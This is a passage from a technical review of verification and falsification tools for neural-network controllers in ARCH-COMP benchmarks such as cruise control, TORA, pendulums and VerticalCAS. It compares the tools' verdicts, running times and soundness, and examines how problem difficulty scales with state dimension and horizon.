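The scenario is more dangerous than the ARCH-COMP version. The lead car starts at 90 to 92 metres and the following car at 30 to 31 metres, so the starting gap can be as small as 59 metres instead of 79. The following car travels at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, and the lead car receives a braking command of −5 instead of −2. The safe-distance rule and the 5-second duration of the check are unchanged. Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's starting speed into ranges of 1 metre per second and report results for six of them.

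| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Nonlinear plant |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | Safe, 9.6 s | Unsafe, 346.6 s |
| 28–29 | Safe, 9.5 s | Unsafe, 277.5 s |
| 27–28 | Safe, 9.8 s | Unsafe, 289.7 s |
| 26–27 | Unsafe, 17.8 s | Unsafe, 315.6 s |
| 25–26 | Unsafe, 19.2 s | Unsafe, 305.6 s |
| 24–25 | Unsafe, 18.1 s | Unsafe, 372.0 s |

The results for the linear plant follow a plausible pattern, since a slower lead car forces the following car to brake harder. If the following car responds at once with a constant command, the linear equations show that it needs a command of about −3.2 from the worst start when the lead car begins at 29 metres per second, and about −4.1 when it begins at 26. In the ARCH-COMP version, the following car could hold its speed for all 5 seconds.

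None of NNV's twelve verdicts was "unknown", although the tool can return that result. In the nine unsafe cases, the over-approximation was inconclusive, and the falsifier then found a real violation among at most 1,000 random runs. This suggests that violations were fairly common. If only 0.3% of the starting states had led to a violation, 1,000 runs would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all.

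The times also give a rough idea of how long the search took. With the linear plant, unsafe verdicts took about 9 seconds longer on average than safe ones, probably mostly because of the additional simulations. With the nonlinear plant, the average time was 318 seconds, nearly 23 times as long as with the linear one. Much of this time probably went into set-based analysis that a successful search at the start would have avoided.

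Tran and colleagues call the results for the nonlinear plant surprising. They attribute the results to training the network on the linear model, and conclude that a small mismatch between the training model and the real system can make a controller unsafe.

The direct effect of the drag can't explain the change. Drag sets a car travelling at 30 metres per second back by only about half a metre over 5 seconds. It also slows the following car more, because that car is faster, so with unchanged commands it would slightly widen the gap. The network must have produced worse commands in response to slightly different measurements, or the two analyses must have differed in some other way. The published verdicts don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't conflict with the 2026 proofs for cruise control, which include drag but start with a larger gap and gentler braking.

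For the linear plant, NNV can also compute the exact reachable set, and from it every initial state that leads to a violation. A designer can use this to see how far the initial set would have to shrink for the controller to be safe, which one simulated run doesn't show. But exact analysis takes much longer, and the times in the table come from the over-approximate method.

### Four falsifiers on reinforcement learning controllers

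Song and colleagues tested stronger search methods on their nine Simulink systems, comparing conventional controllers with networks trained by reinforcement learning. They used two established falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two optimisers each. They ran each combination of optimiser and controller 30 times, with up to 300 simulations per run. No reachability tool ran on any of these controllers.

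In this version of cruise control, the falsifier chooses the lead car's acceleration, and the following car must keep a safe distance for 50 seconds. The table gives the number of successful falsification runs out of 30 and, in brackets, their mean number of simulations and mean time. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are the reinforcement learning algorithms used to train the three networks.

| Search method | Conventional controller | DDPG network | TD3 network | SAC network |
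|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach with Nelder-Mead | 3 (188; 270 s) | 1 (144; 251 s) | 25 (108; 163 s) | 1 (159; 314 s) |
| Breach with CMA-ES | 16 (102; 142 s) | 0 | 16 (31; 77 s) | 9 (99; 264 s) |
| S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing | 2 (148; 148 s) | 1 (147; 219 s) | 0 | 1 (272; 434 s) |
| S-TaLiRo with SOAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four controllers, including the conventional one, can violate the requirement, but whether a run found a violation depended heavily on the search method. On the TD3 network, S-TaLiRo's two optimisers found no violations in 60 runs, which allowed up to 18,000 simulations in total. Breach with CMA-ES found violations in 16 runs, and those runs took 31 simulations on average. Someone who used only S-TaLiRo might have concluded that this network was safe.

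The ranking of the methods also changed between controllers. Nelder-Mead, which moves a small cluster of trial points towards lower robustness, did best on the TD3 network but succeeded only once on the SAC network, where CMA-ES succeeded nine times. On a fuel control network trained with PPO, Nelder-Mead found a violation in every run after about seven simulations. S-TaLiRo's optimisers never found one there, although they were the only methods that falsified the conventional fuel controller.

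For the steam condenser, none of the four methods found a violation with any of the three neural controllers in 360 runs, which allowed up to 108,000 simulations in total. The conventional condenser controller failed in the first simulation of every run. Results were similar for the chemical reactor, where the methods found no violation with the three neural controllers but found one in 118 of 120 runs with the conventional controller.

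Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for AI controllers. The cruise control and fuel control results support this, because some methods failed where others found violations. The condenser and reactor results don't support it, because those networks may meet their requirements. A successful proof would settle whether they do, but another 100,000 simulations wouldn't.

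### Steering runs towards a target

Goyal and Duggirala (2020) use a different kind of search in *NeuralExplorer*. They train a neural network to estimate the inverse sensitivity, which is the change in the starting state that would move the state at a chosen time by a given amount.

In the one-dimensional loop from earlier, the state halves at every control step, so after three steps it is one eighth of its starting value. Moving the state at step 3 by 0.1 therefore requires moving the start by 0.8. Most systems have no such simple rule, so NeuralExplorer learns from simulated runs to estimate how to move the start. It then simulates a run, measures how far the run ends from a target, moves the start by the estimated amount and simulates again.

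Two of the test systems have neural controllers from earlier work on the reachability tool Verisig. One is a car that has to build up momentum in a valley to climb a hill, and the other is a quadrotor with six state variables. Five corrections reduced the distance from the target to between 3% and 12% of its original value for the car, and to between 2% and 13% for the quadrotor. This search took 0.27 seconds for the car, after 10 minutes of training, and 0.67 seconds for the quadrotor, after 25 minutes.

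The targets were randomly chosen states, so these figures measure how well the method can steer a run, not how often it succeeds at falsification. Goyal and Duggirala did not run a reachability tool. They compare the method with S-TaLiRo only in plots of individual cases, and S-TaLiRo is faster in some of them.

Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, improve the method and apply it to 20 neural control systems. Their network learns only the direction in which to move the start, and only for small changes. Two settings control the search. The scaling factor s is the fraction of the remaining distance that each predicted move should cover, and the correction period p is the number of such moves between simulations. If the predictions were exact, the distance to the target after k simulations would be at most

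(1 − s·p)ᵏ × the original distance.

For example, with s = 0.1 and p = 5, each simulation would halve the distance to the target. On one system, the search started 0.43 from its target and had to get within 0.004. The formula gives seven simulations, but the search needed ten because its predictions were imperfect.

For falsification, NExG picks a point in the unsafe set and steers the simulation towards it. Goyal and colleagues compared NExG with S-TaLiRo over 250 runs per system. Each run allowed NExG up to 50 simulations and S-TaLiRo up to 100, or 150 for cruise control. The table gives the mean number of simulations and the mean final robustness for some of the systems that also appear in ARCH-COMP.

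| System | S-TaLiRo: simulations | S-TaLiRo: robustness | NExG: simulations | NExG: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 11 | −0.008 | 3 | −0.008 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 59 | −0.002 | 6 | −0.002 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 55 | −0.002 | 8 | −0.007 |
| TORA, network with 3 × 100 neurons | 88 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.005 |
| Unicycle | 81 | 0.009 | 4 | −0.01 |
| Cruise control, 5 layers | 150 | 0.81 | 14 | −0.002 |
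| Cruise control, 10 layers | 145 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.015 |

S-TaLiRo used its full budget in essentially every run on the five-layer cruise control network, so it must almost never have found a violation there. NExG needed far fewer simulations on every system, although its mean robustness stayed positive for the ten-layer network. The means don't show how many of the 250 runs succeeded.

The comparison also leaves out the simulations that NExG uses for training. For each system, NExG first simulates 40 runs from random starts and ten more from points close to each of them. These 440 simulations exceed S-TaLiRo's whole budget for a single search. Training then takes 8 to 14 minutes. Goyal and colleagues point out that the trained network can serve many different requirements, so training doesn't have to be repeated for each one. On the single pendulum, NExG saves about eight simulations per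 search, so it would need 55 searches to make up for the training runs. On the five-layer cruise control network, it would need four. Goyal and colleagues don't report search times because the two tools run on different platforms.

### Why these violations do not contradict the proofs

The networks in these tests match those in the ARCH-COMP suite in size, but the requirements are very different. NExG's unsafe sets are small boxes that the system must avoid for a short period, and many of the states in them are harmless.

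In the box for the five-layer cruise control network, the lead car is at 116.5 to 117 metres and the following car is at 34.5 to 35 metres, so the gap is at least 81.5 metres. The following car travels at no more than 30 metres per second there, so the ARCH-COMP rule requires a gap of at most 52 metres. NExG counts a run that enters the box as a counterexample, even though the cars are a safe distance apart there under the ARCH-COMP rule.

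The same is true of the cart in the TORA benchmark. Its unsafe box lies well inside the region where the ARCH-COMP version requires the system to stay, and each of its starting ranges is five times as wide as in that version. Goyal and colleagues ran no reachability tool on these problems, so the results show how quickly a search can hit a small target, but not whether it would find a violation that a proof attempt had failed to rule out.

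One experiment comes close to reachability analysis. For a system with two state variables, Goyal and colleagues pushed the end of a run as far as possible in each direction and drew a rectangle around the results as an estimate of the reachable set. They then searched for runs ending at 200 random points in the rectangle and reached 137. Most of the failed searches ended at the edge of the initial set, which suggests that many of the remaining points lie outside the reachable set. A shape that fitted the set more closely gave better results.

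Like an over-approximation, the rectangle can include states that no run reaches. But it lacks an over-approximation's guarantee of including every reachable state, because the search may have missed the most extreme runs. A rectangle that contains no unsafe state therefore doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

Goyal and colleagues also combined two search methods by hand. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 simulations. They gave its best run to NExG as a starting point, and the fourth run from there was a counterexample. A reachability tool could likewise start a guided search from the simulated run that came closest to a violation before returning "unknown".

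### Proof tools as part of a search

FlexiFal, the falsifier by Kundu and colleagues, can also use proof tools to search for violations. It trains a neural network as a substitute for the controlled system, then searches that network with either an attack algorithm or a verifier for standalone networks, such as Reluplex, Neurify or nnenum. An interface translates the network and the requirement into each verifier's format.

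A verifier has an advantage here because it can analyze all inputs to the substitute network. An attack algorithm may get stuck at an input where small changes no longer help, even though a violation exists elsewhere.

A proof that the substitute is safe is much less useful, because the substitute only approximates the original system and its errors may hide a real violation. The proof would apply to the original system only if those errors had a guaranteed bound for every permitted input and the substitute's robustness exceeded that bound.

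## How far can running times and verdicts be compared?

The reachability tools all ran on one server, so their times are comparable to within roughly a factor of two. Falsifiers report numbers of simulations, which can be converted to seconds only by assuming how long one simulation takes. Verdicts are comparable where the tools analysed the same closed loop against the same requirement, but on a few benchmarks the loop or the requirement differed.

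### Times on the shared server

*ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how the competition obtains its times. Developers upload their tool with a list of everything it needs to run. A server with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory then runs the tool in an isolated environment and stores the verdicts and times. All four reachability tools for neural controllers went through this process in 2026, but no falsification tool did.

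The table gives the 2026 times in seconds for instances that at least three tools solved. A dash means no reported result.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.18 | 2.92 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Single pendulum | 4.08 | 0.65 | 0.03 (violated) | 4.14 |
| Unicycle | 8.02 | 10.53 | – | 7.09 |
| TORA, reach target, sigmoid network | 4.73 | 7.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
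| TORA, reach target, tanh network | 2.36 | 5.85 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| TORA, stay in box | 9.00 | 2.85 | – | 65.56 |
| Attitude control | 5.23 | 3.24 | 0.92 (unclear) | 7.18 |

All the running times in the table are for proofs, except the two marked entries. The VerticalCAS proofs each took less than 0.4 seconds.

immrax was the fastest tool on every instance it proved here, but it analyses a slightly different closed loop. Among the other three, the order changes from row to row. JuliaReach was about six times as fast as CROWN-Reach on cruise control and 23 times as slow on the TORA instance that requires the cart to stay in a box.

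The competition used the same twelve benchmarks and the same hardware in 2025 and 2026, so the two sets of results show how much the times vary. Sasaki and colleagues describe the times of CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax as broadly comparable between the two years, but some individual times changed considerably. CORA's proof for attitude control went from 3.4 to 5.2 seconds, and immrax's for cruise control from 0.07 to 0.12. CROWN-Reach was faster on the sigmoid TORA network than on the tanh network in 2025, at 5.3 and 7.5 seconds, but slower on the sigmoid network in 2026. Differences of less than a factor of two, such as those between the three tools on the unicycle, are therefore weak evidence that one tool is faster than another.

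### What the seconds leave out

The running times measure a tool with its final settings and leave out the work of finding those settings. CORA's developers tuned the parameters for every benchmark to balance precision against computing time. For the single pendulum, JuliaReach's developers cut the initial set into twelve boxes of unequal size, which presumably took some experimentation. Holzinger and Ladner point out that, outside the competition, people usually run a tool with its default settings. The organisers have tried secret benchmarks, which developers can't tune for, in the category for linear systems, but the neural category has none.

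The tools also differ in how they use the server's 64 cores. On the TORA box instance, JuliaReach cut the initial set into 240 pieces and analysed them one after another, at about 0.27 seconds each. If the pieces were spread perfectly over 64 cores, the analysis would take four rounds and just over a second, which would make JuliaReach the fastest tool on this instance instead of the slowest. CROWN-Reach used only 12 pieces and can process them in parallel.

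Parallel computing adds overhead, which can make a tool slower on small networks. Wang and colleagues timed their tool POLAR-Express with one thread and with twelve on a six-core machine. For one of the smallest networks, twelve threads took six times as long to bound the network's output (0.54 seconds instead of 0.09). For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, twelve threads cut the time for this step from 809 to 317 seconds.

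Programming languages and hardware support affect the times too. CORA is written in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia, while immrax uses JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code. Sasaki and colleagues warn that anyone comparing times has to allow for these differences. The server's specification lists no graphics processor, so CROWN-Reach presumably ran without the acceleration it is designed to use.

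A software update can reverse a ranking. After changes to the Julia compiler had slowed JuliaReach down, its developers rewrote the libraries that handle Taylor models before the 2026 competition. The proof for the TORA box instance went from 232 to 66 seconds, the single pendulum from 11 to 4 and the unicycle from 16 to 7. On the unicycle, JuliaReach moved from last place to first. The tolerances and the numbers of pieces were the same in both years, so the gain came from the software. Attitude control, however, slowed from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds.

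### Warm-up runs and the 2023 comparison

Wang and colleagues ran several of these tools on one machine for their 2023 paper on POLAR-Express. They noticed that JuliaReach, by default, runs each analysis twice and reports only the second run's time. The first run is a warm-up, but it also does work that the second can reuse, and they considered it fairer to report the first run's time.

Two of their test problems allow a rough comparison with the TORA reach instances. Both have the same initial set, target and number of control steps as those instances, and their networks have the layer sizes that the competition report gives. The table gives times in seconds.

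| Tool | Sigmoid, 2023 | Sigmoid, competition | Tanh, 2023 | Tanh, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| JuliaReach | 19.5 | 0.15 | 19.6 | 0.12 |
| NNV | unknown, 9.9 | 118.3 | unknown, 5.9 | 63.5 |
| POLAR-Express | 0.5 | – | 0.25 | – |

The competition times are from 2026, except for NNV's, which are from 2025.

CORA's times differ by about a factor of two between the studies, while JuliaReach's differ by more than a hundred. The 2026 library update explains only a small part of that, because JuliaReach already needed less than half a second in 2025. On the six smallest problems in the 2023 comparison, each with four networks, JuliaReach always took between 16.6 and 20.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues found that memory allocation took up the largest share of its time. Julia also compiles code when a program first calls it, which probably contributed. JuliaReach's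 times look like a fixed start-up time of around 17 seconds plus an analysis that is usually much shorter.

The competition times evidently exclude most of the start-up time, since a run of 0.12 seconds is too short to include it. Which figure is more useful depends on the task. Someone who checks a single controller has to wait for the start-up, but someone who analyses hundreds of pieces or controllers in one session waits only once for all of them.

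NNV's results show how much depends on who runs a tool. Wang and colleagues tuned each tool for each problem, aiming for sets of similar size so that they could compare running times. Where a tool failed, they reported the best setting they could find. They obtained no proofs with NNV. In 2025, NNV's developers proved both TORA reach instances by cutting the initial set into 384 pieces for the sigmoid network and 768 for the tanh network. The software had two more years of development by then, so better settings may not fully explain the proofs. Still, an "unknown" result from a rival's experiment is poor evidence of what a tool can do.

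In the 2023 paper, POLAR-Express solved every problem and was the fastest tool on most of them, but its own developers chose the problems and the settings, so the ranking should be read with similar caution.

### From simulations to seconds

Participants in the falsification category use computers of different speeds and different MATLAB versions, so Khandait and colleagues compare numbers of simulations, and reporting elapsed time is optional. A simulation count doesn't depend on the computer, but it leaves out any work a falsifier does between simulations.

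To convert simulation counts into seconds, suppose hypothetically that simulating one 40-second run of the levitating magnet takes 0.5 seconds. For the magnet's basic requirement with three constant segments, random sampling needed 277.2 simulations on average, which would take about 139 seconds. ATheNA needed 52.9, which would take about 26 seconds. If a simulation took 0.05 seconds, the times would be about 14 and 2.6 seconds.

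The second step is to add the time for choosing inputs. Only Part-X has a published figure for this. On the same problem, simulation took 87.3% of its total time. If that share also applies up to the first counterexample, its mean of 145.8 simulations would take 73 seconds, out of a total of 84 seconds. The other 11 seconds would be Part-X's own calculations, about 0.07 seconds per simulation. With a simulator ten times as fast, these calculations would take longer than the simulations.

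The missing time could change GLLMPro's ranking. With at most eight inputs per call to the language model, its mean of 158.2 simulations requires at least 20 calls. GLLMPro needs 119 fewer simulations than random sampling, which saves about 60 seconds at the hypothetical 0.5 seconds each. If a call takes more than 3 seconds, random sampling finishes first. If each simulation took an hour, the calls would add little to the total time. ARIsTEO is designed for models that are this slow to simulate. It may run up to 1,500 simulations of its faster surrogate, but only simulations of the original model count towards the competition's result.

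The results leave out manual preparation, as they do for the reachability tools. ATheNA's developers had to reverse-engineer each model to write the scores by hand. FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its initial dataset by trial and error, looking for the smallest value that still led to a counterexample. A low count can therefore partly reflect earlier runs that it does not include.

The conversion also helps to compare search with proof on a safe controller, such as the one for cruise control, where a falsifier would use its whole budget of 1,500 simulations and end without a verdict. If a compiled simulation of the six equations took a hypothetical 0.001 seconds, the search would take 1.5 seconds, which is within the range of the four tools' proof times. At 1 second per simulation, which is plausible for a Simulink model, it would take 25 minutes. Song and colleagues' times for their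 own, longer cruise control task work out at about 1.5 seconds per simulation. Whether search is faster than proof therefore depends mainly on the simulator.

### When the tools analyse different loops

The two verdicts on the single pendulum are compatible because immrax lets the network update its output continuously. immrax's proofs for cruise control and TORA also apply only to this continuous loop, so they don't rule out a violation in the benchmark's version. immrax's short running times are hard to compare for the same reason.

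The results reported for immrax on attitude control are contradictory. The results table lists the verdict as "falsified", but in the text the developers write that they verified the benchmark using polytopes. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction. In that report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues followed the table and wrote that immrax had found counterexamples for both the pendulum and attitude control. They attributed both to the continuous updates.

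The details fit the text better than the table. For the pendulum, immrax's developers give the starting point of a violating run. For attitude control, they plot a computed reachable set beside the unsafe box and mention no violating run.

The benchmark's description may have caused the confusion. It requires the system to stay out of the unsafe box for 3 seconds, then says the aim is to show that this requirement "does not hold". CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the requirement holds. The remark may have meant that the unsafe box is unreachable, but a program that followed it literally could record a successful proof as "falsified". Whether or not this guess is right, the entry shouldn't count as evidence against the controller without a published violating run.

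Smaller changes to a model can matter too. In the unicycle benchmark, a disturbance of at most 0.0001 acts on the car's acceleration. JuliaReach's developers treat it as an unknown constant, so their proof doesn't cover a disturbance that varies during the run. But if the network did not react, even the largest constant disturbance would change the speed by only 0.001 and the distance travelled by 0.005 over the 10 seconds.

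The rules also provide a discrete-time version of each plant, made with the forward Euler method, which calculates each new state from the rates of change at the start of the step. For a benchmark with little slack, this approximation could decide the outcome, so a verdict on one version of the plant is not automatically valid for the other. For example, the single pendulum's worst corner has an angle of 1.175 and an angular velocity of 0.2. From there, a constant deceleration of 2.2 radians per second squared brings the angle to exactly 1 after 0.5 seconds, just in time to meet the requirement. Ten Euler steps with the same deceleration give 1.0275, which violates it.

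### One pilot response instead of all

In VerticalCAS, the tools fix the pilot's response instead of covering every permitted acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran each instance once with the middle acceleration and once with the worst, which brings the aircraft closest together. JuliaReach used only the middle one. At an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the verdict is "verified" with the middle acceleration and "falsified" with the worst.

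A short calculation shows how close this case is. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it at 22.5 feet per second. The calculation assumes that the network advises against descending from the first second on, and that the pilot may then accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. The table gives the vertical distance between the aircraft, in feet, for the nearest start of 129 feet. This distance must stay above 100 feet.

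| Time | Middle choice (9.39) | Worst choice (8.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 129.0 | 129.0 |
| 1 s | 111.2 | 110.5 |
| 2 s | 102.8 | 100.1 |
| 3 s | 103.8 | 97.7 |

With the middle acceleration, the pilot stops descending in time and passes the low point with less than 3 feet to spare. With the worst acceleration, the distance falls below 100 feet in the third second. The same assumption about the network's advice reproduces the published verdicts for all four climb rates and both choices of acceleration.

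A violation with one permitted acceleration is enough to refute the full requirement, so the requirement fails at −22.5, −25.5 and −28.5. The proofs at −22.5 are correct for the simplified problem, but they cover only the middle choice of acceleration. Someone who read only JuliaReach's results might wrongly conclude that this case is safe.

At −19.5, both choices lead to a proof, which is good evidence but not a proof for every pilot. A pilot with three options each second can respond in up to 3¹⁰ (59,049) ways over ten seconds. Different responses lead to different states, where the network might give different advisories. CROWN-Reach also checks at each control step that the network gives the same advisory for the whole computed set, but only along the one response it follows.

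### Counterexamples that the checker did not confirm

In the falsification category, Khandait and colleagues check whether each reported counterexample's inputs stay within the permitted ranges, whether the run violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with that verdict. Their software is still at an early stage, so when it rejects a counterexample, the falsifier isn't necessarily wrong.

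Some rejections result from the way a tool treats time. FalCAuN, a falsifier that learns a finite automaton from the system's behaviour, observes the signals only at intervals. Suppose the gap between two cars has to reach 15 at some moment, and does so briefly between two observations. FalCAuN would record only smaller gaps and report a violation, but the checker would reject it because the full run meets the requirement. The current version also tracks the highest and lowest values between observations, but this solves the problem only if the requirement doesn't nest one time operator inside another. For the chain of five cars, the checker failed to confirm FalCAuN's results on a requirement that nests three time operators.

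Another cause was rounding. In the fuel control model, one requirement only allows throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found counterexamples with angles just below this, but the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checker rejected them as out of range. Khandait and colleagues conclude that both the tool and the checker were right.

Neither of these models has a neural controller. The magnet does, but the organisers do not explain the unconfirmed counterexamples that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for it. They plan to investigate the remaining discrepancies and look for errors in the checker.

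This casts doubt on the two tools' success rates on the magnet, but not on the violations themselves. The checker confirmed counterexamples that ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo found for the basic requirement. It also confirmed counterexamples that ForeSee and GLLMPro found for the wider tolerance, and that Ψ-TaLiRo found for the NNx variant with fixed inputs. It is therefore well established that each requirement can fail, at least in the fixed input format.

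### Soundness problems in CORA

A mistake in a reachability tool can be more serious, because the tool can then report an unsafe controller as verified. In their 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues reported that CORA's simulations and reachable sets both differed from those of the other tools on a system with three state variables. They also reported that CORA's computed sets for the quadrotor failed to contain its own simulated runs, so the sets weren't over-approximations.

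These problems may have had different causes. Ordinary simulation involves no set calculations, so if the simulations on the small system already differed, CORA was most likely using a different model, perhaps because someone had entered an equation or a scaling factor incorrectly. On the quadrotor, CORA's sets did not match its own simulations, which points to an error in the set calculation or a difference between the models used for the two.

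It is unclear whether CORA's developers traced or fixed either problem, and the 2026 competition report mentions neither. Its results are somewhat reassuring, though, because CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all 20 instances where both reached a verdict. These include proofs for a quadrotor with the same number of state variables and the same network size as the one in the 2023 comparison. The two tools use different methods, so a gross error in CORA would probably have caused at least one disagreement.

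However, agreement on verdicts can miss small errors. A tool whose reachable sets are slightly too small would still return the right verdict on any controller with a comfortable margin. Comparing the sets with simulated runs, as Wang and colleagues did, can expose this error, because a single run outside the computed set shows that the set is wrong.

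## How does the difficulty grow with state dimension and horizon?

Extra control steps and extra state variables can each multiply a reachability tool's work, because errors build up from step to step and splitting sets along more dimensions multiplies the number of pieces. In the 2026 competition, however, the number of state variables was a poor predictor of difficulty. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that a quadrotor with twelve state variables meets its requirement, but no tool could prove the same for a cart-pole with four state variables on its full initial set. The number of state variables matters even less for a falsifier, because a falsifier searches only over uncertain starting values and input signals.

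### The price of splitting

In the one-dimensional loop from earlier, the state halves at every control step, but interval arithmetic makes each range half as wide again. One cut through the initial set [−1, 1] moves the first "unknown" from step 2 to step 4. To see what further cuts achieve, take a piece with centre c and half-width w. After k steps, interval arithmetic turns it into an interval with centre 0.5ᵏ·c and half-width 1.5ᵏ·w. With N equal pieces, w is 1/N, and the outermost piece stays within the limit of 2 as long as

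0.5ᵏ·(1 − 1/N) + 1.5ᵏ/N ≤ 2.

After a few steps the first term is negligible, so N must be about 1.5ᵏ/2. A proof over ten steps takes 29 pieces, and one over twenty steps takes 1,663. A proof over fifty steps, the length of the cruise control benchmark, would take about 320 million.

Now treat n copies of this loop as one system with n state variables. Cutting every dimension into N parts gives Nⁿ boxes:

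| Control steps | 1 state variable | 2 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 17 million |
| 10 | 29 | 841 | 707,281 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 1,663 | 2.8 million | 7.6 × 10¹² | 4.5 × 10³⁸ |

These copies don't influence each other, so a tool that analysed them one at a time would need only n × N pieces. This is rarely possible for real plants, because their state variables affect each other, as a pendulum's angle and velocity do.

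Everything in the table depends on the computed set growing by half per step. With zonotopes, the computed set in the same loop shrinks by a quarter per step, so one piece is enough for any horizon and any number of copies. The width of the initial set matters much less than the growth rate. Starting from [−0.1, 0.1], a tenth of the original width, interval arithmetic without cuts lasts seven steps instead of one.

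More dimensions also make each piece take longer to compute. A polynomial of order 5 has 21 coefficients in two variables, 126 in four and 6,188 in twelve. JuliaReach's developers avoided this growth in the competition by using only first-order polynomials in the starting values, which have 13 coefficients for twelve variables. These polynomials are less precise, so splitting has to compensate for the lost precision.

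### How many pieces the tools used

The tools in the competition used far fewer pieces than the table lists. Two of the problems, the TORA instance in which the cart has to stay in a box and the "less robust" double pendulum, each have four state variables and 20 control steps. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach cut TORA's four starting ranges into 4, 4, 3 and 5 parts, for 240 boxes. For the pendulum, JuliaReach used 72 boxes and CROWN-Reach 225. By comparison, interval arithmetic on four copies of the simple loop would need 7.6 trillion boxes.

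These counts amount to about three or four parts per dimension. If the number of parts needed grew by a fixed factor per control step, four parts after 20 steps would mean growth of about 7% per step, compared with 50% in the simple loop. This suggests how much of the growth the better set types remove, but the estimate is rough because developers choose the splits by trial and the slack differs between problems.

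CROWN-Reach proved the pendulum safe in 67 seconds. JuliaReach took 825 seconds with a third as many boxes, and CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach's developers split the set into five parts along each angle and three along each angular velocity, whereas JuliaReach's developers split it into two along each angle and into three and six along the velocities. At about 11.5 seconds per box, JuliaReach could in principle finish in about 23 seconds using all 64 of the server's cores.

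Each pendulum box took JuliaReach about 42 times as long as a TORA box, even though the two problems have the same number of state variables and control steps. Several other differences could explain this. TORA's plant has a single nonlinear term, 0.1·sin(x₃), while the pendulum's equations contain fractions built from sines, cosines and squared velocities. JuliaReach's developers also set a much stricter error tolerance for the pendulum, 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.03, and the pendulum's starting ranges are three times as wide. Network size can't be the reason, because the pendulum's network is smaller, with 50 hidden neurons compared with TORA's 300.

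The horizon in seconds explains even less. The TORA proof covers 20 seconds and the pendulum proof only one.

### Twelve state variables against four

The number of state variables does not determine how hard the problems in this table are. If it did, the quadrotor would be the hardest and the cart-pole one of the easiest. The times are in seconds.

| Instance | State variables (uncertain at start) | Control steps | Width of starting ranges | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
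|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, stay in box | 4 (4) | 20 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 (4) | 20 | 0.3 | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Attitude control | 6 (6) | 30 | 0.01 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 (6) | 50 | 0.8 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 (4) | 500 | 0.1–0.2 | smaller set only | unknown | – |

Sasaki and colleagues list CROWN-Reach's cart-pole result under the name "Balancing", or so it seems, since no other benchmark fits that name.

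Attitude control has more uncertain starting values and more control steps than the double pendulum, but its starting ranges are only a thirtieth as wide, and all three tools verified it within eight seconds.

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach's developers cut each of the three position coordinates into eight parts and one velocity into two, leaving the other two velocities whole, which makes 1,024 boxes. The plant's equations don't depend on position, so position affects the motion only because the network takes it as an input. The cuts along the two horizontal coordinates therefore multiply the number of boxes by 64 just to narrow the network's input ranges, although the requirement concerns only the altitude. Cutting each of the six uncertain dimensions into eight parts would instead make 262,144 boxes, and doing so for all twelve state dimensions would make 69 billion.

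CORA proved the same instance about a hundred times as fast, and Sasaki and colleagues don't mention any splitting for that run. The choice of method affected difficulty here more than a few extra dimensions plausibly would.

The cart-pole has a third as many state variables but ten times as many control steps. CORA proved it in 227 seconds, but only after its developers had shrunk each starting range to 40% of its width. Splitting each full range into three would give 81 pieces, each smaller than the set CORA proved, but pieces away from the centre could be harder to prove, and CORA's developers report no such run. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps cause the difficulty, because each interaction between network and plant can enlarge the computed set.

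Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison with the quadrotor doesn't prove it, because the two problems differ in other ways, including how precise the requirement is. The cart-pole's position and angle start within ±0.1 and must end within ±0.001, so the computed set has to shrink by a factor of 100. The quadrotor's altitude starts within ±0.4 and must settle within ±0.06 of its target, a factor of about seven.

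The plants also amplify errors differently. With the benchmark's parameters, a small tilt of an uncorrected pole grows by about 11% per control step, or by a factor of more than 10²³ over 500 steps. The network's corrections prevent this in the real system, but a tool that doesn't keep each tilt matched to its correction has to allow for some of that growth. Near hover, the quadrotor behaves like a chain of integrators, so an uncorrected error grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

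The competition results don't isolate the effect of the horizon, because they include no series in which one tool with fixed settings analyses one controller over longer and longer horizons. However, *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) reports how errors grow within a single run of a tool. On a small plant with the equations dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁³ and dx₂/dt = u, where both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9, POLAR's error interval for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third control step to ±4.47 at the fourth, while 1,000 simulated runs stayed close together. On a TORA system, Verisig 2.0 stopped when its bound on the control input had reached ten million, although the spread of the simulated runs grew only roughly linearly.

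Tian and colleagues chose these cases to motivate a competing method, so the runs are not typical. But they show that the growth rate can change and that a proof can fail within a step or two.

### The same task with a differently trained network

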